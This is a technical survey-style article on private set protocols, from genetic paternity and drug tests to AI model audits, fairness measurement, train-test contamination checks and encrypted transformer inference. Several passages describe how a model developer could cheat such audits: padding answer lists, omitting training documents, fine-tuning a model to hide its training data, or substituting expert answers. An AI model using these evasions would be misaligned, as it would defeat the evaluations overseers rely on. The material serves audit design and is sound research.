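Baldi and colleagues leave open the problem that a malicious client in their compatibility test could inflate its list to harvest genetic information unrelated to the test. A healthy client could enter the mutations for any disease and learn whether the other person carries it. A list with all four letters at every position would have 12 billion items and reveal almost the entire genome. The server would notice a list that long, but a list of 500 entries is enough to look for nine diseases that each need as many entries as Roberts syndrome.

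Stronger cryptography doesn't prevent this harvesting. The paper's security arguments cover semi-honest parties, and its definition assumes that nobody misrepresents the size or content of their input. Versions secure against malicious parties already existed and added little overhead, but a client who harvests lies only about its list, and even the imaginary intermediary T couldn't detect that.

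An earlier private paternity test by Bruekers and colleagues had the same weakness. A participant could run several tests with invented profiles and piece together the other person's profile. Baldi and colleagues criticise that test for this, but their own test has no defence against it either.

In the drug test, the regulator's signatures solve most of the problem, because the company can look only for letters the regulator has approved. This is practical because regulators already examine new drugs. But the regulator signs each item separately, so a company with several approved drugs could combine their fingerprints in one run, and the patient would see only a longer list.

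Signatures work less well for paternity tests. Even if a laboratory signs each person's 25 fragment records, a man who wants to avoid being identified as the father can replace some of his with invented ones. These match nothing, so the test comes out negative. Signatures prevent false matches but not false mismatches. That is enough for the drug test, because a company that caused a false mismatch would only lose a customer. In a contamination check, however, a developer would benefit from a false mismatch, as the man does.

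For the compatibility test, an authority could sign the mutation lists of recognised diseases. A healthy client could still use the signed list for a disease they don't carry. To prevent that, the authority would have to give each list only to carriers, and would then know who they were.

A protocol can close the paternity loophole by accepting only certified data, though someone still has to check that the certified genome belongs to the right man. Blanton and Bayatbabolghani (2016) do this in *Efficient Server-Aided Secure Two-Party Function Evaluation with Applications to Genomic Computation* by adding certified inputs to garbled circuits, a general method of secure computation in which one party encrypts a circuit of logic gates and the other evaluates it without seeing the values inside. Certified inputs give stronger protection than the usual definition of security against malicious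 parties. With a server's help, their paternity, compatibility and ancestry tests run in seconds or less.

A participant might also leave out part of a genome. *Balancing Security and Privacy in Genomic Range Queries* (Hwang, Ozturk and Tsudik, 2023) deals with requests for a stretch of the genome, where the tester needs to know that the stretch is complete.

### Why secret tests cost more than public ones

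The paternity test is fast because geneticists had already found a tiny set of markers that can stand for the whole genome. These markers are public, so each person can reduce a genome to 25 items in private before the protocol starts.

The drug fingerprint is even shorter, at two or six items, but the patient doesn't know which ones they are. Any position the patient left out might be the one the company needed, and asking which positions mattered would reveal the test. Mittos, Malin and De Cristofaro (2019) explain in their review of the field, *Systematizing Genome Privacy Research*, that a test must process the whole genome to hide which positions it examines. The patient can do most of the work in advance but must still send the tester the entire encrypted list.

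For the phone version, De Cristofaro and colleagues had the patient upload the masked genome to a cloud provider and keep only the secret exponent on the phone. The tester exchanges less than 2 KB with the phone, then looks up the results in the cloud. The abacavir test took the tester 141 milliseconds and the tpmt test 301 milliseconds. This version adds another party to trust, because the patient and the cloud provider could work together to find out which parts of the company's fingerprint matched the patient's genome. Private information retrieval, a technique for looking up an entry without revealing which one, could hide the lookups, but De Cristofaro and colleagues left it for future work.

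When there is no established set of markers, a random sample can sometimes replace it. De Cristofaro and colleagues use one in an ancestry test, which measures how similar two sets A and B are by the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. To estimate it, the two sides agree on a random value and use it to draw matching samples of k items each, a technique called MinHash. They then run PSI-CA on the samples. The error is on the order of 1/√k, so 10,000 items give an error of about 1%, however large the original sets are. On two phones, this took 78 seconds after preparation, compared with an estimated 273 days for whole genomes.

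Sampling works for estimating overall similarity but not for finding something rare. A sample of 10,000 from the roughly 3 million known single-letter variants would include a given mutation only about once in 300 samples, so sampling would be useless for the drug test.

An AI audit with secret prompts has neither of the paternity test's advantages. The developer doesn't know what the auditor will ask, so it can't cut the model down to the relevant part. Even if it knew the prompts, nobody knows of a short list of weights that would show whether a model can exploit software flaws.

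### How the tests have held up

Two 2012 Android phones completed the paternity test over Bluetooth in 244 milliseconds with 14.1 KB of traffic. The test took 784 milliseconds without advance preparation and with the steps run one after another. Sixteen people tried the app on mock genomes and gave it an average of 82 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. UC Irvine offered a version on Google Play called FatherFinder, which also used simulated genomes. These trials show that the software is quick and easy to use, but not how well it works for real families or when someone has a reason to cheat.

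Later protocols changed who learns what. *Privately Matching k-mers* (Bedő, Conway and colleagues, 2016) hides the matching items and returns only a label attached to them, such as a diagnosis. This protects a testing company's database, and one version tolerates small genetic differences. *PREDICT* (Ugwuoke, Erkin and colleagues, 2020) tests for disease risk and reveals the result only to the genome's owner. It handled 10,000 single-letter variants in about 96 milliseconds, though it too assumes semi-honest parties.

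Mittos and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on genome privacy, including Baldi and colleagues' 2011 paper, and identified ten problems. De Cristofaro co-wrote both the 2011 paper and the review, which makes the criticism more credible. One problem is the data format. The drug test needs every letter at its exact position, so if the sequencing machine inserts or drops a letter and nobody notices, the later positions shift and the test fails. Baldi and colleagues had shown that the tests tolerate randomly misread letters, but they didn't consider insertions because those are rare.

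Genomes also stay sensitive for much longer than encryption stays reliable. Standard recommendations for key lengths cover at most 30 to 50 years, but a genome reveals information about descendants who aren't born yet. Mittos and colleagues consider the 2011 tests less exposed than most, because the parties exchange encrypted data only during a run and don't store it. That doesn't seem true of the drug test, where the patient publishes the masked genome and anyone can keep a copy. The concern is smaller for AI audits, because both models and test sets go out of date within years.

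The 2011 experiments used cryptography that is now dated. They relied on 1,024-bit numbers and the hash function SHA-1, in which researchers have since found flaws. Using 2,048-bit numbers would make each step several times slower on the same hardware, but the paternity test would still take only tens of milliseconds.

The review includes a survey of 21 experts, who rated the importance of each problem from 1 to 10. Long-term security had a median rating of 9, as did the loss of usefulness when a protocol fixes in advance what a doctor or researcher may see. A doctor who runs a private test can't look at other parts of the genome when the result is puzzling, and an auditor who tests a model this way would face the same restriction.

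Protection against malicious parties had a median of only 6. Some experts expected cryptographers to solve the problem, and some thought it reasonable to assume honest behaviour in medicine. De Cristofaro and colleagues had similarly argued for the drug test that patients usually trust their doctors, inspectors can check the records of a run, and a doctor who cheats can lose their licence. This reasoning is weaker for AI audits because developers have no licence to lose and have more to gain from a good result.

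Few of these protocols have reached patients. Mittos and colleagues point out that consumer genetics companies make money from their customers' data, and would lose that income if they couldn't see the data. Hospitals may have more reason to use the methods. In a trial in Lausanne, doctors ran private tests on the encrypted genetic markers of HIV-positive patients. Research on the original problem also continues. In *Secure Paternity Testing with Homomorphic Encryption*, Balde and Chua (2026) test for paternity using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any computation on encrypted data.

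## Which parts of a model audit can be done by comparing sets, and which cannot?

Baldi and colleagues could test genomes with set protocols because each side could write its data as a list, and the answer depended only on which items the lists shared. Some questions about AI models have the same form. A government agency may want to know whether its model makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another, but a different agency may hold the ethnicity data. An auditor may want to know how many of its test items appear in a developer's training data. In such cases the developer trains and runs the model as usual, and the protocol only has to compare lists of data or results.

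### Accuracy by demographic group

Private Join and Compute, an open-source protocol from Google, extends PSI-CA by attaching a number to each item on one side's list. It reveals how many items the two lists share and the sum of the numbers attached to the shared items. Google developed it for advertising, where one company knows who saw an ad and another knows what each customer spent. They can compute the total spent by people who saw the ad without showing each other their records.

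*On Deploying Secure Computing*, by Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, explains that the protocol combines double masking with additive homomorphic encryption. In an audit, a statistics agency might hold the ID numbers of people in one ethnic group. The model owner might hold the ID numbers of the people it tested its model on, each with a 1 if the model was right about that person and a 0 if it was wrong.

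1. The agency hashes each of its IDs, masks it with a secret exponent, and sends the masked IDs in shuffled order.
2. The model owner masks these values again with its own exponent, shuffles them and returns them. It also sends its own list in shuffled order. Each entry has a masked ID and an encrypted 1 or 0, which only the model owner can decrypt.
3. The agency adds its mask to the IDs on the model owner's list and looks for them among the doubly masked values from step 2. The number of matches is N.
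4. The agency multiplies the encrypted numbers attached to the matches, which gives an encryption of their sum. It re-randomises this encryption, so that the model owner can't work out which entries went into it, and sends it back with N.
5. The model owner decrypts the sum, K, which is the number of people in the group about whom the model was right. The accuracy for the group is K/N.

*Official Statistics for Responsible AI* (Lazovich, Walton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The agency's list has IDs 1, 2 and 3. The model owner's list has IDs 2, 3 and 901, each marked 1 if the model's prediction was correct and 0 if it was wrong. ID 2 has a 1, and the other two have a 0. IDs 2 and 3 are on both lists, so the number of matches (N) is 2, the sum of their values (K) is 1, and the accuracy (K/N) is 50%. The agency never sees the 1s and 0s, and the model owner never learns which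 IDs matched.

xD, a technology team in the US Census Bureau where Lazovich and Walton worked, built a demonstration of this audit. The bureau has demographic data on individuals, which many other agencies lack and need to check their models. xD's *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025) explains that the bureau would divide its data by group, and the other agency would run the protocol once for each group and compare the results. In the demonstration, each group has its own server on cloud.gov, a federal cloud platform. The agency's computer sends encrypted correctness values to every server and gets an encrypted sum back from each.

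The demonstration used only public data. xD's *Privacy-preserving model auditing demo* (2025) describes how the team got it to run on government computers. The team adapted a code library from Facebook that implements several protocols of this kind, but cloud.gov's outer network didn't support the library's method of communication. xD added a program to translate between the two, which meant giving up efficient streaming of large datasets. xD says it wanted to show what was possible, and it hopes the Census Bureau will eventually offer such checks as a service. In the second post, xD promised a third, but its news page listed none as of June 2026.

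xD's posts include no running times, but Google's figures suggest that cost isn't an obstacle. With 100,000 entries on each side, one run took 74.4 seconds of computing and 8.1 MB of traffic. Ion and colleagues put the price at 0.084 cents, three quarters of it for the traffic. They also describe a way to handle all the groups in one run. The agency sends its masked IDs in separate batches, one per group, and the model owner shuffles them only within each batch. This costs about the same as a single run without groups.

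Cheating is a bigger problem. *Enabling Third-Party Audits of Algorithmic Systems with Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Walton and Lazovich, 2024) lists "privacy attacks" among the protocol's disadvantages. In one easy attack, the model owner attaches a 1 to one person and a 0 to everyone else, so the sum shows whether that person is in the ethnic group. If the owner attaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to different people, a single sum identifies all the group members among them, because every combination has a different total. Google's settings allow sums of up to 32 bits, which is enough to expose 32 people per run.

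The agency can't see this because the numbers are encrypted. Ion and colleagues let the agency stop the protocol when there are too few matches, but that doesn't help here, since the number of matches can be large. They also suggest adding random noise to the result. Noise large enough to hide a single 1 wouldn't hide a value in the millions, so the agency would also need proof that every encrypted number is a 0 or a 1.

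The agency also can't tell whether the 1s and 0s are true. A model owner that entered a 1 for everyone would get an accuracy of 100%. Google's protocol assumes semi-honest parties. A later version, in *Two-Sided Malicious Security for Private Intersection-Sum with Cardinality*, is secure against malicious parties, but it can't detect false inputs either. xD's version is better suited to an agency looking for flaws in its own model than to one checking a developer that wants a good score.

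### LinkedIn's version for uncertain groups

xD's method needs a list of who belongs to which group. LinkedIn doesn't have one, because only about 6% of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*, describe how the company measures fairness by race without assigning anyone to a group.

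A testing team at LinkedIn first estimates the probability that a member belongs to each of six census categories, based on surname s and location g. For category r, the estimate is

Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(r | s) · Pr(g | r) / Σ Pr(r′ | s) · Pr(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all six categories, r′, and the probabilities on the right come from public census tables. The formula assumes that within a category, surname and location are unrelated. That isn't quite true, since people named Kim, for instance, are more common in Koreatown in Los Angeles than among Asian Americans elsewhere.

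The team then computes a weighted average. If p is a member's probability of belonging to the group, and f is 1 when the model was right about that member and 0 otherwise, the group's estimated accuracy is

Σ pf / Σ p.

Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model was right about the first and the last. The estimate is (0.8 + 0.1)/(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1), or about 64%.

The model's owners hold the values of f and send them encrypted to the testing team. The two teams match their records by double masking, as in Private Join and Compute. The testing team can then multiply each encrypted f by the matching p, because additive homomorphic encryption allows multiplication by a known number. The testing team adds up the products, and the model's owners decrypt only the totals. This took about 8 minutes for a million records on each side and less than an hour for 20 million,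 on a cluster with 100 worker processes.

As added protection, LinkedIn randomly changes about 5% of the self-reported answers before using them, and it caps the estimated probabilities, by default at 82.5%, so that no member's group is certain. Its rules also require a minimum number of records and forbid repeated measurements in which only a few entries change. Without that last rule, a team could measure a group with and without one person and learn about that person from the difference.

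In a sample measurement, a hypothetical classifier had a false positive rate of 0.121% for White members and 0.126% for Black members. Badrinarayanan and colleagues left out the homomorphic encryption for this measurement, so it illustrates the statistics more than the full system. A gap this small may not mean anything. Estimates based on surnames and locations can be biased and tend to be worse for young people.

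Both teams work for LinkedIn, which can discipline either of them if it cheats. An outside auditor has no such power over a developer, and may also need to hide the test questions from it. Neither LinkedIn's system nor xD's demonstration has to do this, because the model's owner already has the test records and runs the model on them itself. In both cases, the protocol hides the demographic data.

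### Overlap between training data and a secret test set

A set protocol seems a natural way to check for contamination, because the check compares two lists. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 30 leading models and found that only 9 came with open training data or adequate figures on overlap.

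Most developers that measure overlap cut both texts into overlapping sequences of n tokens (words or pieces of words), where n is often 13, and look for sequences that appear in both. For example, a 12-word sentence contains 10 three-word sequences. If 3 of them also appear in the training data, the sentence has an overlap of 3/10.

To do this privately, the auditor would cut its secret prompts into 13-word sequences, the developer would do the same with its training data, and the two would run PSI-CA. There seems to be no published case of this. The nearest cryptographic work is *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models* (2024), in which organisations remove duplicate texts without pooling their data, but they are partners training a model together and are not testing one another.

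Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler procedure, which some developers have used. Outsiders publish the test sets and a script, and the developer runs the script on its private training data and returns an overlap score for each test item. The company Writer did this and found some overlap with 13 of 27 test sets. Meta and Cohere also showed interest, but the procedure didn't spread. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives. The procedure protects the training data but can't be used with a secret test set, because the developer needs a copy of the test.

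The private version would be large but feasible. If each of the auditor's 1,000 prompts has 200 words, they contain 188,000 sequences in total. Training sets often take up several terabytes, or on the order of a trillion words, and so contain up to a trillion sequences. At 16 bytes per hash, the developer would send up to 16 TB. At the speed Ling and colleagues measured for PSI-CA with public-key operations, the masking would take up to two years on one laptop or less than a day on a thousand, which is little work for a company that can train a frontier model.

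Sampling would greatly reduce the data transfer and computation. If both sides kept only the sequences whose hash, written as a decimal number, ends in three zeros, each list would shrink by a factor of about 1,000. The developer would send 16 GB, and a single laptop could do the masking in a day. A leaked prompt would then have a 17% chance of producing a match, because most prompts would have no sequence left in the sample. But if 100 prompts had leaked, about 17 would produce matches, which is more than enough to detect the leak.

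The count would need careful interpretation, because 188 matches could mean that one whole prompt has leaked or that 188 prompts each contain a common phrase. Zhang and colleagues found matches on the alphabet and on stock phrases from exam questions. Batches would help, as they do for demographic groups. If the auditor sent each prompt's sequences as a separate batch, it would learn how many matched for each prompt, and 150 matches out of 188 for a single prompt would be hard to explain as coincidence.

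Missing paraphrases is a more serious weakness. Changing every thirteenth word of a 200-word prompt takes 15 changes and leaves no 13-word sequence intact. Translations and summaries also go undetected. Matching shorter sequences would catch more rewording but also more common phrases. Duddu and He (2026) point out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that even the set protocols that tolerate small differences can't match records by meaning. They instead have a language model compare the texts inside secure hardware.

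As with any set protocol, a dishonest developer could leave documents off its list. An honest developer might also omit some by mistake, because training has several stages with different datasets, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers don't always keep track of these.

The developer takes a risk too. The auditor could enter passages from a copyrighted book instead of prompts and find out whether the developer had trained on it. Authorised PSI would prevent this, but the signing authority would see the prompts.

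### Looking for contamination in the model itself

An auditor who doesn't trust the developer's list can look for statistical traces of the test items in the model's behaviour. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such methods on 25 models. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct, while guessing on a yes-or-no question would get about half right.

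LLM Dataset Inference did best under controlled conditions. It compares how well a model predicts the text of the suspect items with how well it predicts a reference set it has never seen. If the model predicts the suspect items better, it has probably trained on them. The method gave the right answer in 28 of 32 cases with Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public.

But the method assumes that the two sets are alike in every other way. When Zarzecki and colleagues applied it to three sizes of the open model OLMo 2, it wrongly flagged the training portions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, for all three sizes. They had used each benchmark's test portion as the reference set, and the training and test portions may differ in style or difficulty.

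Post-Hoc Dataset Inference doesn't need an existing reference set because it has a small language model write one. When the small model had only 2,000 texts to learn from, about the size of a benchmark, its writing was too easy to tell from the real text, and the method got 12 of 32 cases right. This rose to 23 when the small model could learn from nearly the whole dataset, but a benchmark has no more text to learn from.

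CoDeC checks whether showing the model another item from the same dataset helps it predict the suspect item. If this doesn't help, the model may already have been trained on the dataset. CoDeC can broadly separate training sources from unrelated benchmarks, but it gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset that were used in training and the parts that weren't, so it is a poor way to tell whether particular test items have leaked.

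An auditor with its own secret prompts could avoid the main weakness of LLM Dataset Inference. It could write twice as many prompts as it needs, choose half at random for the test, and keep the rest as a reference set, so that the two halves differ only by chance. To apply the method later, the auditor would need the probability the model assigns to each token, which a developer may not provide. It would also need to run the reference prompts through the model, which would expose them to the developer unless another safeguard kept them hidden.

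Zhang and colleagues note that a developer could also work against such methods by fine-tuning its model (training it further) so that it doesn't reveal its training data. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can support a transparent record of the training data but can't replace it. A private overlap check depends on the same record, so it seems most useful where someone can inspect how the developer keeps that record.

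### Scoring answers against a hidden key

Set protocols can also compute a test score, as long as the developer may see the questions. The developer runs its model on the n questions and makes a set of pairs, each with a question number and the model's answer. The auditor makes a similar set with the correct answers. A pair appears in both sets only if the model got that question right, so

accuracy = |developer's pairs ∩ auditor's pairs| / n.

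PSI-CA gives the auditor the number of shared pairs. Here is an illustration with four multiple-choice questions:

| Question | Developer's pair | Auditor's pair | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, B) | (1, B) | Yes |
| 2 | (2, A) | (2, C) | No |
| 3 | (3, D) | (3, D) | Yes |
| 4 | (4, C) | (4, A) | No |

The count is 2, so the accuracy is 50%. The developer doesn't see the answer key, and the auditor doesn't see which questions the model got right.

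PSI-CA offers little benefit over current practice. Benchmarks such as GLUE and SuperGLUE already keep the correct answers hidden from everyone but an authorised evaluator, as *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) describes. That evaluator can score a model's answers without any cryptography. PSI-CA would also hide the model's answers from the evaluator, which matters only if those answers are sensitive.

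A developer could also enter several answers to the same question. Entering all four options for every question would give a score of 100%, but the auditor would notice that the list was four times too long. The developer could instead enter two answers where the model is split between two options and none where it would only be guessing, which would raise the expected score without changing the list's length. Private equality testing would prevent this by allowing exactly one answer per question.

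Neither protocol can show that the answers came from the model. A developer that can read the questions could have experts answer them or use a stronger model than the one it sells.

The method also requires answers that match exactly, so it works for multiple choice and for numbers in an agreed format, but not for essays or code. In the running example, the auditor has to find out whether the model's program exploits a software flaw. There are many ways to write such a program, so the auditor has to run it.

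### Why hiding the questions too would take an impossible table

To keep the questions secret as well, the auditor could put the text of each question in its pairs instead of a number. The developer wouldn't know which questions to answer, so its set would need a pair for every possible question.

Comparing sets can measure a model's accuracy on secret test cases if the model has few possible inputs. Suppose a credit model takes five pieces of information about an applicant, each with ten possible values. There are 100,000 possible applicants, so the developer can run the model on all of them and list each applicant with the model's decision. The auditor enters its test cases with the correct decisions, and private set intersection cardinality (PSI-CA) counts the matches in seconds. The developer doesn't learn the test cases, and the auditor learns only the score.

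A language model has far too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion prompts of two tokens, which a large company could perhaps list. For prompts of ten tokens, or about seven or eight words, the number is

50,000^10 ≈ 10^47.

Even if a trillion computers each filled in a trillion rows per second, finishing this table would take more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. A table of every possible 200-word prompt, at roughly 270 tokens each, would need about 10^1269 rows. Many models also generate their replies partly at random, so even a complete table would record only one of the possible replies to each prompt.

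The auditor could shorten the table by publishing a pool of a million questions and secretly choosing 1,000 of them. The developer would run its model on the whole pool and enter a million pairs, while the auditor would enter only its 1,000. The developer would see every question without knowing which ones the auditor chose. But it would have to run the model on 1,000 times as many questions as the audit uses, and it could still train on the pool. For the hacking test, the auditor would also have to publish a million sensitive prompts.

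Recent proposals for testing a secret model with secret prompts use a different method. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), for instance, describes sending both the prompts and the weights to an enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read.

### Why a neural network isn't a small set

If the list of a model's replies is too long, the developer could try entering the model's weights instead, pairing each with its position as Baldi and colleagues did with the letters of a genome. An item might be "0.0173 at position 238". A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, but size isn't the main difficulty.

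The auditor has nothing useful to compare the model's weights with. If it had a second weight file, PSI-CA could count the positions at which the two files agree. If every position matched, the files would be identical, but comparing one hash of each file would show this with far less work. If only some positions matched, that might suggest that one developer had copied part of another's model, but it wouldn't show what either model can do.

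Counting the weights two networks share does not show whether they behave alike. Suppose a network has two weights and multiplies its input by the first and then by the second. With weights 2 and 3, it turns an input of 1 into 6. A network with weights 6 and 1 also gives 6, though the two have no weight in common. A network with weights 2 and −3 shares its first weight with the original but gives −6. In a large network, a developer can reorder the units within a layer, along with their connections, and the model will give the same replies even though most positions in the file now hold different numbers.

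The genetic tests relied on short lists of mutations or markers that geneticists had already found. Nobody has found such a list for a model's weights. A weight's effect depends on the weights before and after it and on the prompt. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, but that part varies from token to token, so the developer can't discard the rest in advance.

Some simpler models can be tested by comparing sets. For example, a spam filter might give each word a number of points and flag a message if the total is above 6. The developer has the list of words and their points, and the auditor has a secret message. Private Join and Compute can find the words they share and add up the points. If "urgent" has 3 points, "prize" has 5, and the rest of the message has none, the total is 8 and the filter flags the message. Ion and colleagues describe a reverse version that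 gives the total to the side without the numbers, here the auditor. The developer doesn't see the message, and the auditor doesn't see the points for each word, though it could work them out by testing one word at a time.

This works because the filter calculates only one sum. A neural network also computes weighted sums, but thousands of them in each layer. It then applies a further step to the results, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes them to the next layer. If the protocol revealed the first layer's sums, an auditor could work out that layer's weights by trying enough different inputs and solving the resulting equations. The intermediate results therefore have to stay hidden from both sides throughout the network, which requires secure inference, a way of running the whole model by secure computation.

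## What does it take to run a neural network when neither side may see the other's input?

Cryptographers build secure inference from secret sharing, garbled circuits and homomorphic encryption. Each tool suits some of a network's operations better than others, so many systems combine them.

### Multiplying two secret numbers

Suppose the auditor's prompt contains the number x = 7, the developer's model has the weight w = 5, and running the network requires multiplying them. In secret sharing, each side splits its number into two random-looking parts and gives one to the other side. This example uses arithmetic modulo 100 to keep the numbers short, so only the last two digits count. The auditor splits 7 into 60 and 47, which add up to 107, and sends the 47. The developer splits 5 into 81 and 24 and sends the 81. One part alone reveals nothing about the original number, because the 47 could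 be part of any number from 0 to 99.

Adding shared numbers is easy, since each side can add its own parts. Working modulo 100, the auditor gets 60 + 81 = 41 and the developer gets 47 + 24 = 71. These add up to 12, which is 7 + 5.

Multiplying is harder because the product includes terms such as 60 × 24, where each side holds one of the factors. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers a and b and their product c. Before the run, each side gets a part of each number, and neither knows the full numbers. In this example the triple is (3, 4, 12).

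1. Each side subtracts its part of a from its part of x, and its part of b from its part of w.
2. The two sides exchange the results and add them up, so both learn that x − a = 4 and w − b = 1. This doesn't reveal x or w, because a and b are random and unknown to both.
3. Since x = 4 + a and w = 1 + b, the product is

xw = (4 + a)(1 + b) = ab + 4b + a + 4 = 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35.

4. Each side applies this formula to its own parts of ab, b and a, and one of them adds the final 4.

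| | Auditor's part | Developer's part | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 60 | 47 | 7 |
| w | 81 | 24 | 5 |
| a | 90 | 13 | 3 |
| b | 38 | 66 | 4 |
| c = ab | 55 | 57 | 12 |
| x − a | 70 | 34 | 4 |
| w − b | 43 | 58 | 1 |
| xw | 1 | 34 | 35 |

Neither side sees the 35. The auditor has a 1 and the developer has a 34, and they can use these parts in the next calculation.

The two sides need new random numbers each time, because using the same mask for two secret numbers would reveal the difference between them (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026, *FuseFSS*). A third party called a dealer can prepare the triples without seeing either side's input, but a dealer who secretly works with one side could expose the other's secrets. The two sides can instead make the triples themselves with slower cryptography. For a matrix product, they use a triple of random matrices and need only one exchange of messages,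 whatever the size of the matrices.

Secret sharing works with whole numbers, so systems store 1.5 as 15 and 2.5 as 25. The product is 375, which stands for 3.75, and the two sides have to drop the last digit to get back to one decimal place. They can't do this exactly by each dropping the last digit of their own part, because carries between the parts affect the result. When Ma and colleagues ran BERT-base, an older language model with about 110 million parameters, this rescaling took 204 of the 1,150 milliseconds.

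### Comparing numbers with garbled circuits

Running a network also requires checks such as whether x is negative. Neither side can tell from its own part of x, and the check is hard to compute with additions and multiplications. Garbled circuits are better suited to it.

One side, the garbler, writes the calculation as a circuit of logic gates. It picks two random strings for each wire, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it makes a table with four rows, one for each combination of inputs. Each row contains the correct output string, encrypted with the two input strings for that combination. The garbler shuffles the rows and sends the tables to the other side, the evaluator.

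The evaluator has one string for each input wire, so it can decrypt only one row of each table. That row gives the output string, but the evaluator doesn't know whether the string stands for 0 or 1. It repeats this through the end of the circuit, where the garbler tells it how to read the final strings. The evaluator gets the strings for its own input by oblivious transfer, so the garbler doesn't learn that input.

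Garbled circuits need only a few rounds of messages, however long the calculation, but multiplication requires much more traffic than comparison. Comparing two 32-bit numbers takes about 32 AND gates, while multiplying them takes about a thousand. At a typical 32 bytes per AND gate, that is 1 KB for a comparison and 32 KB for a multiplication. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token. Garbling all these multiplications would take about 250 TB of traffic per token.

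Some newer systems use function secret sharing for comparisons instead. A dealer gives each side a key in advance. During the run, the two sides reveal x plus a random mask, and each applies its key to this masked number to get its part of the answer. The run requires little communication, but the keys are large and can be used only once.

### Computing on encrypted prompts

With homomorphic encryption, the auditor encrypts the prompt, the developer runs the model on the encrypted prompt, and the auditor decrypts the result. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and the two sides don't have to exchange messages at every step.

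A language model has to multiply numbers together, and fully homomorphic encryption can do this while both numbers are encrypted, unlike the additive encryption used in the genetic tests. Most systems that run language models this way use a scheme called CKKS, which packs tens of thousands of numbers into one encrypted block and works on all of them at once. Its security depends on the difficulty of ring learning with errors, a mathematical problem about lattices.

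Each multiplication uses up part of a limited budget. When the budget runs out, the developer has to refresh the block by a slow procedure called bootstrapping. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one refresh took about 19 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). In *Cerium* (2025), reading a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B takes 5,890 refreshes.

Homomorphic encryption works well for short, fixed calculations. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the CKKS scheme to check whether an AI agent's next action resembles known unsafe actions, without showing the action to the company that does the checking. The user's computer first reduces the action to 256 numbers. The company then only has to compare these with 16 examples, which takes 0.176 seconds. The encrypted and unencrypted checks led to the same decision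 in all 760 cases tested.

Some of these systems protect only the prompt. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as public. A developer who used such a system wouldn't send its weights to anyone, but the random noise in the encrypted result can contain information about them. The usual remedy is to add more noise before returning the result.

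### One layer of a transformer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, which pass each token through a stack of similar layers. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. A layer changes this list as follows:

1. Normalisation rescales the list by dividing it by the square root of the average of its squared numbers.
2. Three matrix products turn the list into a query, a key and a value.
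3. The model multiplies the query by the key of every token so far, which gives each of those tokens a score.
4. Softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1.
5. The model uses these fractions to take a weighted average of the tokens' values, and applies another matrix product.
6. After a second normalisation, the list goes through two more matrix products, an activation function called SiLU, and a final matrix product.

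The matrix products contain nearly all the arithmetic, and without encryption they take most of the time. But they consist entirely of additions and multiplications, which suit both secret sharing and homomorphic encryption. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that cryptography reverses this pattern, making softmax, normalisation and activation functions the slow steps.

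Softmax shows why. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the usual method finds the largest score and subtracts it from each, which gives 0, −1 and −2. It then takes the exponentials, which are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, and divides each by their sum, 1.50, to get 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finding the largest of 128 scores takes 127 comparisons, and neither the exponential nor the division is a simple sum or product.

CKKS can divide only by repeatedly improving a guess, which takes many multiplications and refreshes. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured this at 41 to 46 seconds on an ordinary processor, and cut the time to 4.8 seconds by switching to TFHE, an encryption scheme that can look up the answer in an encrypted table. TFHE handles one number at a time, so *ROSETTA* uses it for the division, which softmax needs only once per list of scores, and leaves the exponentials, one per score, to CKKS.

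The square root in normalisation is similarly difficult, but it is needed only once per token. SiLU computes x/(1 + e^(−x)) for thousands of numbers at a time.

In *Cachemir* (2026), the CKKS system on which Yu and colleagues build, these non-linear steps take over 70% of the time needed to generate a token. In SIGMA, a 2024 system based on function secret sharing, these steps and the rescaling of fractions together take 56% of the running time on BERT-base. Ma and colleagues reduced this share to 42% by replacing SIGMA's separate protocols for each function with one general method.

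The non-linear steps don't always take most of the time, though. Ma and colleagues measured them at only about 36% of the time on GPT-Neo, a larger model. *MOAI* (2026) reports that the matrix products in Llama-3-8B take far longer than the activation function. As cryptographers speed up the non-linear steps, the matrix products may again take most of the time.

### How approximation changes the model

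Systems based on CKKS replace each non-linear function with a polynomial, a formula that uses only additions and multiplications. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 is a simple approximation of the exponential e^x. At x = 0.5 it gives 1.625, close to the true value of 1.649, but at x = −4 it gives 5, while the true value is 0.018.

Real systems use much better polynomials, but each is still accurate only within a chosen range. A wider range requires a longer polynomial and so more multiplications. Fan and colleagues choose the ranges by running ordinary text through the model and adding a safety margin. They note that this doesn't guarantee every input will stay within range.

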